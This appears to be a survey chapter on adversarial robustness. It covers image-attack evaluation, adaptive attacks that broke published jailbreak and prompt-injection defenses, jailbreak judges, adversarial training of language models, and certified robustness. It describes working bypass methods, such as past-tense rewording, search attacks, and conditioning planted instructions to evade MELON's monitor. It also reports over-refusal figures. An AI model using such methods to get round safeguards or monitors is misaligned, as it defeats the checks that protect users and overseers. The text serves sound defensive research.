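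Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. In ordinary PGD the user chooses it, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. The new versions start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, they halve the step size and go back to the image with the highest loss so far.

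The other change is to the loss. For a picture of a cat, with the logits sorted from largest to smallest, the new loss is

−(cat logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 2 for ship, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5, so the trick behind defensive distillation no longer works. The loss turns positive when another category's logit exceeds the cat's.

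The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth makes random changes without using gradients, which helps when a defense masks them.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two of the models, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim it was the best possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard likewise lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022), so a tailored attack can still lower a model's score.

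### A published defense undone by a minus sign

Bad evaluations continued even after the field had a standard test and a published checklist. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted SABRE, a defense that cleans up a picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

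The SABRE paper contained two warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by half its range, which is impossible because such an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. On a speech dataset, it reported higher accuracy under attack (95.7%) than without one (83.6%). In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) showed GPT-4 a screenshot of each result along with the checklist, and GPT-4 spotted both problems.

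He then broke four versions of the code in a row:

1. The test code replaced the defense's real gradient with a crude approximation that it did not need. Without the approximation, accuracy fell to 0%.
2. The designers added a rounding step, with a home-made gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. With a sensible gradient in its place, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture.
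3. A new version rounded values to eight levels, so the gradient was zero and the model appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini ignored the rounding during the search, and accuracy fell to 0%.
4. The last version had no rounding, but running PGD on it raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient made the model better, going the other way should make it worse. He put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

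In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he showed a recording of the fourth break, in which the model's accuracy fell from 92% on unaltered pictures to 5% on an attacked subset, worse than guessing.

SABRE's designers wrote that it withstood adaptive attacks, meaning that AutoAttack did no better against it than PGD. AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so this was a static test. Carlini called the case an "n equals 1 anecdote", and it can't stand for the whole field. But the reviewers missed the bugs even though they were visible in the published numbers and the problem is the best understood in adversarial machine learning.

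### Twelve language defenses

By October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, language-model researchers had gone back to static tests. They usually tested a defense by running old jailbreaks against it, or an automated search that was designed for something else and given little compute. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the state of image testing ten years earlier.

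Of the twelve defenses tested, two are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a calendar entry. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

The defenses fall into four families. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to the model's input. Training defenses fine-tune the model on known attacks. Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defenses set a trap that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

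Nasr and colleagues had four kinds of attacker and picked those most likely to work on each defense. All four repeat a loop of proposing an input, scoring the result and improving on the best attempts:

- The gradient attacker was greedy coordinate gradient search, described earlier. They used it on one defense only.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It had five tries per session, saw the target's response and a score after each, and went through further training on the results. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the section of the defense's own paper that explains the method.
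- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising inputs, a second model to grade them from 1 to 10, and up to 800 queries per task.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, travel and calendars. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. The next table shows seven of these defenses. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defense in place.

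| Defense | Family | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
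| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The eighth, Meta SecAlign, is a model fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a training defense against jailbreaks (see the section on new jailbreaks), and in every case against StruQ, a third training defense. It also got past RPO, a prompting defense against jailbreaks, 98% of the time, and the gradient attacker did so 96% of the time. Against the last of the twelve, Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

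Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Several failed in ways that image researchers would recognize. Attackers beat the filters by searching for inputs that fooled the filter and the model together, the same way the ten detectors were beaten in 2017. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. An attacker who knew this could write an instruction that applied only in the real run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

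Nasr and colleagues report above 90% success against most defenses, which is accurate for the models where the attack did best. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack reached 47% against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard, compared with 75% against no defense. They believe a bigger budget would close the gap, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses that make the agent fix its plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not work against them in most of the chosen tasks. They note that such defenses suit only some tasks.

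### People against automated search

The human participants and the search attacker both tried to break the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on every one.

That comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people were trying and the search had one run per task. Three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a motivated individual, and the crowd easily beat it. The participants did not know whether there was a defense, or what it was, so a crowd that did know might have needed fewer tries.

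This is the opposite of what happened with images, where a few lines of gradient code beat any person. Nasr and colleagues think this makes testing language defenses more like ordinary computer security. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defense spend some time trying to break it by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack.

### Is an attacker with no budget limit realistic?

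Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. One objection is that most real attackers do not, and that a defense might be worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation.

They reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anybody has, as with a good cipher. But a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in that sense.

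The paper's own query counts support its case better than this argument does. When the search attack succeeded on Gemini, the median number of queries was 13 with no defense and between 14 and 46 with the defenses in the table. On GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. The attackers had a large budget but mostly did not need it, since a person could type that many messages in an afternoon.

A better complaint is that the search attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. A real attacker would get less feedback, and repeated failures might also get their account closed (see the section on deployed systems). Still, the human participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters without seeing these scores.

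### Why text has no AutoAttack

AutoAttack can test almost any CIFAR-10 classifier because the attacker has the same goal, the same limit on changes to the image and, in most cases, a useful gradient. The exceptions are defenses that break the gradient, and such defenses show known signs.

For text, as Rando and colleagues argue, harm has no formal definition, the input has no agreed limit, and the available searches are unreliable. Nasr and colleagues had to write a new scoring rule for each kind of defense. Against Data Sentinel, for example, the score combined how likely the model was to do the attacker's task with how likely it was to repeat a secret key, because the defense checks for that key.

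The search attack from Nasr and colleagues is the nearest thing so far to an AutoAttack for text. With the same settings across 32 combinations of model and defense, it exposed weaknesses that static attacks missed. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted every static attack in AgentDojo, while the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. It would be reasonable to expect researchers to test every new defense against prompt injection with at least this attack. But a low attack success rate would be weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images, because people found attacks in the 31% of cases where the search failed. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers not to treat such attacks as a target to train against.

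### Counting successes

A tester of jailbreaks has to decide whether each answer is harmful, often thousands of times.

Early studies searched the model's answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. If a reader asks the publisher's chatbot who the murderer is and it agrees to tell but names no one, this method counts a successful jailbreak. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges still count any answer that is not a refusal, however useless. Attackers can fool a judge as they can any other model. And a defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers. Human judges are imperfect too, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

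The choice of judge can change which model looks safest. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven small open models the same 250 prompts and scored the answers with two judges. The first was a rule that counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. The second was a language model, Phi-4, that sorted answers into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused.

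| Model | Success by the rule | Harmful or partly harmful, by Phi-4 | Harmful only, by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model by the rule and the second safest by Phi-4's broader count. Much of the difference arises because the rule looked for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and Llama 3.1 often wrote a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 responses that the rule counted as successful attacks on Llama 3.1 were refusals of this kind. The rule also counted garbled answers as successes when models had failed to decode an encoded request.

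Phi-4 is not a reliable standard either. Niloy and Rahaman have not compared its ratings with those of human experts, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was itself one of the seven models it graded. Across all seven, it rated 29.1% of answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful, so the reported rate of harm depends heavily on whether partly harmful answers count.

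Niloy and Rahaman also tested four defenses, using the flawed rule on 20 fixed prompts. A system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1. They call these results provisional. The test was static, and the prompting defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked had also looked good on static tests.

An automated attacker will exploit flaws in the judge that scores its attacks as readily as flaws in the defense. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which scored well but revealed nothing about the defense. For this reason, they checked all their reported attacks by hand. Their results for the eight defenses they tested in AgentDojo are also less exposed to this problem, because software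 can usually check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email to the attacker, without judging harm. Their jailbreak results against RPO and Circuit Breakers depend on judging whether each answer was harmful.

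## Does training on known jailbreaks protect against new ones?

Developers can train a model only on attacks that people have already found or that a program finds during training. Attackers keep looking for new ones afterwards, so the value of the training depends on how well it protects against attacks it did not include. Researchers who report protection against "new" jailbreaks can mean quite different things by "new".

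Suppose the publisher of the detective novels trains its chatbot on a hundred conversations in which a reader poses as the author and asks for the murderer's name, each paired with a refusal. A tester could then try:

- new requests of a known kind, such as posing as the author of a different novel
- a held-out attack, such as asking for the diary entry
- an adaptive attack, designed after studying the trained chatbot

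*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a new-request test. The method teaches a model to answer a disguised harmful request as it would answer the plain one. The training data pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them, and the test uses 100 other requests in the same format. A good score means the model has learned to recognize harmful requests disguised in that way, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of disguise.

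### Penalizing a region and penalizing examples

PGD training on images searches the whole norm ball around each picture and corrects the worst error it finds there. Training on collected jailbreaks has no such search. With x₁ to xₙ for the jailbreaks, the objective is just

minimize over θ: the average, over i from 1 to n, of L(θ, xᵢ, refusal)

Suppose that inputs are single numbers and the model should refuse everything between 1 and 3. Training on 1, 2 and 3 lowers the error at those three points, but a flexible model can still comply at 1.5. PGD training with a radius of 0.5 would search around each point and cover the whole range, so it could find the mistake and correct it. Text has no defined halfway point between asking for the murderer's name and asking for the diary entry, so there is no interval to search.

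Training on separate examples can help because networks often behave sensibly between them. But the training objective doesn't require this, and how far the correction spreads depends on what the model learned from the examples. Training on a whole region of inputs doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside it, such as rotated images.

### Refusing collected jailbreaks

Jain and colleagues tried a simple version of adversarial training in 2023. To avoid a slow search for attacks at every update, they used harmful prompts written by people for an earlier red-teaming project. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion weights, on ordinary instructions mixed with these prompts, each paired with a stock refusal. The harmful prompts made up 20% of the mix. Attack strings found by greedy coordinate gradient then succeeded on 96% of harmful requests, the same as without the added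 prompts. When they instead gave the extra training to a model that already followed instructions, the success rate was 95%.

The model had not learned to refuse in the first place, so this result was not a failure to generalize. It still complied with 94% of plain harmful requests after the first kind of training and 89% after the second. A harsher version, which also penalized harmful answers, made the model repeat "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. Lowering the share of harmful prompts to 5% did not help.

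Commercial models had far more refusal training and did learn to refuse plain requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested how well this training generalized by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. The equivalent for the publisher's chatbot would be refusing "Who is the murderer?" but answering "Who was the murderer?"

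"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. Success on GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1% for the plain requests to 88%. The plain requests got only one try each, but a single past-tense attempt still worked on 57%. Success reached 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama 3 8B, both of which had refused every plain request. A stricter judge gave lower figures, such as 65% for GPT-4o, but the pattern was the same.

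Rewriting requests in the past tense worked best for hacking and fraud and less well for harassment, perhaps because harassment requests contain words that reveal their intent. The future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history.

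They then fixed the problem on GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense requests with refusals, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested it on harmful requests that the training had not covered, and on harmless requests about similar topics:

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
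| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

It is easy to train a model to resist a known jailbreak, at least on new requests of the same kind, but training that blocked it completely made the model refuse over a fifth of the harmless requests. More varied training data might reduce these refusals.

Newer models than those in that study have the same weakness. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 harmful requests based on crime and political manipulation in West Africa, each phrased in several forms. The models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of the present-tense requests, 84.4% of the past-tense ones and 42.8% of the future-tense ones. The differences between tenses are more informative than the rates themselves. The high rate for present-tense requests suggests that many of them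 were mild, and some concerned things like cheating in exams. An account of how students cheated five years ago isn't very dangerous either, and the main judge was another language model.

Such failures may have two causes, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Said and Sani adopt. First, a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be harmless, so an attacker can phrase a request to favour helpfulness. Second, a model learns to read many languages, codes and styles from a vast body of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. In 2023, for example, attackers could get past GPT-4's refusals by translating requests into languages that were rare in its training data.

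Developers have partly closed that gap. Said and Sani also tested requests in Hausa, a West African language. On present-tense requests, GPT-5.1 answered safely 61.7% of the time in English but only 30.0% in Hausa, while the other two models were slightly safer in Hausa. But developers don't always close the gaps they know about. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a jailbreak published for the previous version worked unchanged on every request.

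### Attacks optimized during training

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, found a way to run greedy coordinate gradient search inside the training loop. One attack string took 20 minutes to find from scratch, so their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 strings and goes on improving them:

1. Pick eight strings from the pool and run five rounds of search on each against the current model.
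2. Update the weights on those eight strings, together with some ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with new strings, so that the attacks stay varied.

The update in step 2 adds up three losses:

−log(1 − p(agreeing phrase)) − log p(refusal) + the usual loss on ordinary conversations

If the model gives the agreeing phrase a probability of 90%, the first loss is 2.3, and at 1% it is only 0.01. The third loss stops the model from refusing everything. In a sense, R2D2 has a region made up of all the strings the search could produce, but the search visits very few of them.

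After 500 updates of adversarial training, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs, greedy coordinate gradient attacks succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust of the 33 models tested. The gain was smaller against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR, in which a second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. Putting requests in the past tense raised the success rate on R2D2 from 23% to 98%, the highest of any model Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested.

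Training on optimized strings may generalize better to longer strings of the same kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues from 2025, in which training on suffixes of one length protected against suffixes up to roughly the square of that length. Training on short suffixes would take much less compute, but it does not help against an attacker who asks in ordinary sentences.

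R2D2 also reduced usefulness more than it first seemed to. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that researchers usually ran safety tests with the chat template (the formatting that marks a user's message) but ran most usefulness tests without it. With the template on, R2D2 often refused harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, such as a request for a story, because it had partly learned to refuse that style.

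### Perturbing numbers instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search by attacking the token embeddings. Their attack starts from a harmful request and takes ten gradient steps that make a harmful answer more likely, while keeping each token's embedding close to its original value. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, even with the altered embeddings. The attack aims at one particular harmful answer, whereas image training lowers the probability of any wrong label.

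Perturbing embeddings gives adversarial training for language models a real norm ball that takes little computation to search. Training this way took 299 times less computation than R2D2. Most embeddings in the ball correspond to no text, so it is unclear whether training on them protects against attacks that people can type.

Training on known jailbreaks partly protects against new ones. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on text attacks not used in training, including greedy coordinate gradient search and PAIR. Attack success fell substantially, in some cases to zero, and the models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did. The robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests because text attacks are slow to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers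 an explanation for why the protection carries over. For a simplified linear transformer, a theoretical upper limit on the model's error under text attacks falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. Real transformers are not linear, so this is only suggestive.

Another version attacks the activations, the numbers a model computes in its middle layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that activations represent more abstract ideas than embeddings do, so training against changes to them might address the source of the harmful behaviour. They used PGD to alter the activations at four layers of Llama 3 8B, each within its own norm ball, and combined this with the embedding attack.

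Against the combined method, the most successful of six text attacks worked 6.8% of the time. That attack, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, worked 48.8% of the time on the original model. Refusal training alone also did well against most of the attacks, but it raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method cut it to 3.3%. The combined method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find wordings by hand that got through.

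### Circuit Breakers and a kind of attack nobody had trained on

Circuit Breakers, another 2024 method that works on the model's internal activations, trains the model so that activations associated with harmful content lead to a refusal. It therefore does not depend on a list of attacks, and it was meant to stop any attack that ends in harmful content. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker later succeeded on every request.

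Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compared most of these methods on the same model and the same 100 harmful requests. One of their attacks, inpainting, was published in late 2025, after the other methods. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker supplies a harmful answer and has the model write a question that would naturally precede it. For the publisher's chatbot, the attacker would supply the diary entry and have the model write a question that a reader might have asked.

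The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. "Random changes" means sending many randomly altered copies of a request. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answers.

| Training added | Greedy coordinate gradient | PAIR | Random changes | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
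| Attacks on embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Attacks on activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Embedding attacks and optimized strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Inpainted questions only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Inpainted questions and embedding attacks | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

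The four older methods did well against most of the older attacks but badly against inpainting. The models trained on embedding or activation attacks also became less useful, answering about 20 percentage points fewer of the harmless questions. Circuit Breakers seems to avoid this drop, but its training data included the harmless questions used in this test.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two kinds of error. Adversarial training can miss the worst change near a training prompt, and its prompts can fail to cover the requests people might make. Embedding attacks address the first problem, which nearly all earlier work had concentrated on. Rewording a request in the past tense exploits the second. Hu and colleagues' method addresses both by generating 16 natural questions for each harmful answer and running embedding attacks on those questions.

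Training on more varied questions seems to have helped. Increasing the number of generated questions per harmful answer from 1 to 16 reduced inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. The quality of the questions also mattered. Among models equally willing to answer harmless questions, training on the 16 generated questions that worked best as attacks gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 that worked worst.

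But inpainting was a held-out attack only for the older methods. Hu and colleagues trained their own model on inpainted questions, so its 32% comes from a test on new requests of a kind it had seen in training. The model trained only on inpainted questions is a fairer test of their idea, and random changes still succeeded against it 88% of the time. They also prove that their method comes close to minimizing the average error over natural harmful prompts, provided that the diffusion model imitates real text well, but an attacker can pick the rare prompt that works.

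### Go programs

Perhaps developers could keep finding new attacks and training on them until none were left. The board game Go is a good place to test this. The attacker can make any legal move, so attacks aren't confined to a norm ball, but the choice of moves is limited and the rules determine who wins. The best Go programs also play far better than people.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary, which amateurs can easily beat, won 97% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. One of the researchers learned to beat KataGo the same way by hand.

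KataGo's developer began including such positions in its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, using 8% as much computation as had gone into the defense, and it won 92% of games. It still exploited rings, but slightly different ones. They also found an unrelated attack that won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

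Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The defender usually learned to beat every attacker it had faced so far. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that was not part of the nine rounds used less than 5% of the defender's computation and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The training did help somewhat, since that attacker won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer did not remove the weakness.

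The rings all look much the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against them. KataGo learned to handle each version it trained on but didn't learn the general idea. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to run out of attacks, but there is some reason for optimism. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a way to produce many varied attacks with less computation might make the approach work.

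### Reasoning about a written policy

Developers can explain the general idea to a language model in words, which they can't do with a Go program. OpenAI did this with o1, its first series of models trained to reason at length before answering. It taught them to think about its written usage policies as part of that reasoning, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model that consults a rule might recognize a harmful request however the user phrases it.

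Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested past-tense requests on two of these models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 78% on o1-preview and from 3% to 84% on o1-mini. A stricter judge put both at 50%. The answers were often less useful to an attacker than those of earlier models, for instance giving general advice on how to write a harmful article instead of the article itself. Summaries of the models' reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, followed by a decision to answer because it was about history. In those cases, the models detected the possible harm but misapplied the policy.

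OpenAI's later models are still somewhat vulnerable to past-tense requests. In Said and Sani's test, GPT-5.1 answered 45.8% of present-tense requests safely and 15.8% of past-tense ones. The study does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the rest of the training.

### Newer and larger models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against known types of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, agreed.

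| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording, guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewording, counting only attempts that drew an answer | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

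The fixed disguises once worked well and now almost never do, which fits the evidence that developers can train away a known trick. Repeated rewording is also a known method, but it produces a new prompt each time and still works on a modest share of requests. Most of the successful attacks worked within the first two rounds.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and the least robust overall. Repeatedly rewording requests that endanger children succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% against Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 was much worse at resisting persuasion. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference but hardly all of it, because a stronger attacker should not improve child-safety results. The study tested finished models, so it can't show which training method caused these changes.

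Larger language models have not been much more robust either. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family. Robustness differed widely between families, and they concluded that training data and methods matter more than size. In 2026, Niloy and Rahaman also found no link among seven smaller models. Larger image classifiers were more robust after adversarial training, but the language models in these comparisons had whatever safety training their developers had given them. Whether adversarial training also works better on larger language models is still an open question.

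### Generalizing from a rule

The best reason to expect language models to do better than image classifiers or Go programs is that they already have the relevant concept. KataGo had no general concept of a ring of stones in danger. A language model can explain that answering "Who is the murderer?" or "Who was the murderer?" would reveal the same secret. Training might then only have to connect refusal to that concept, and a few examples could be enough.

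There is some good evidence that a defense can resist jailbreaks without being trained on examples of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) is a defense that strengthens or weakens the output of a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks, and one also trained on human-written jailbreaks and optimized strings rejected 96.6%. Both wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. This is better evidence about held-out attacks than about adaptive ones, because Circuit Breakers also did well on standard attacks before an adaptive attacker broke it.

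*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found a similar result in a smaller experiment. It trained a model never to output the word "purple", and the model also nearly always avoided the French word "violet" when asked in French, without being told to. After further training against optimized suffixes, the model became worse at avoiding the word in French, even though the training included ordinary questions. Narrow adversarial training can apparently weaken this kind of generalization, as it did in some image classifiers.

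A model can identify a request as harmful and still answer it, which weakens the argument. The o1 models identified past-tense requests as possibly harmful and answered them anyway. Franco read a sample of the persuasion attacks that worked on Fable 5.1, and in about a fifth of them the answer began with a refusal or a warning. For example, the model would decline to help with emotional abuse, then list the tactics as things to watch out for.

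A second problem is that many attacks work by giving the model false facts. The editor who asks the publisher's chatbot for the murderer's name may be lying about her job, and understanding the rule perfectly would not reveal the lie. A model that has learned the rule should therefore do well against disguises, such as ciphers, foreign languages and strings of gibberish, and less well against plausible excuses. The newest models behave roughly this way. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in none of Franco's attempts to get software exploits from it, but in 45.6% of the attempts to get help with psychological manipulation, where an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher studying coercion.

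## What can be proved about a defense

A test covers only the attacks someone tries. A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's answer to a particular input stays the same for every altered version of that input in a stated set, including versions nobody has tried.

The small linear model described earlier shows why a norm ball makes such proofs possible. Its total for the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.4, and it answers "cat" for any total above zero. If an attacker may change each number by at most 0.05, the total can fall by at most 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.3, so the answer is still "cat". This calculation covers infinitely many altered inputs because the ball limits how far each number can move, and the weights determine how much those changes can affect the total.

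Deep networks are much harder to certify. In 2019, exact methods, which always determine whether the ball contains a bad input, could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Faster methods sometimes failed to certify safe inputs, and they did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet either.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by proving something about a vote among many runs of a network. To classify a picture:

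1. Make many copies and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

If the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change as long as the total (Euclidean) size of the attacker's change is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With p = 99%, it is about 1.16.

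Altering a picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out which arrangement of the network's mistakes, here 10% of the cloud, would help the attacker most. In this worst case, a straight boundary 0.64 from the original picture has all the mistakes on its far side. Moving the picture 0.3 towards the boundary leaves 75% of the copies on the "cat" side, and moving it 0.64 leaves half. The argument depends on the network only through p, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

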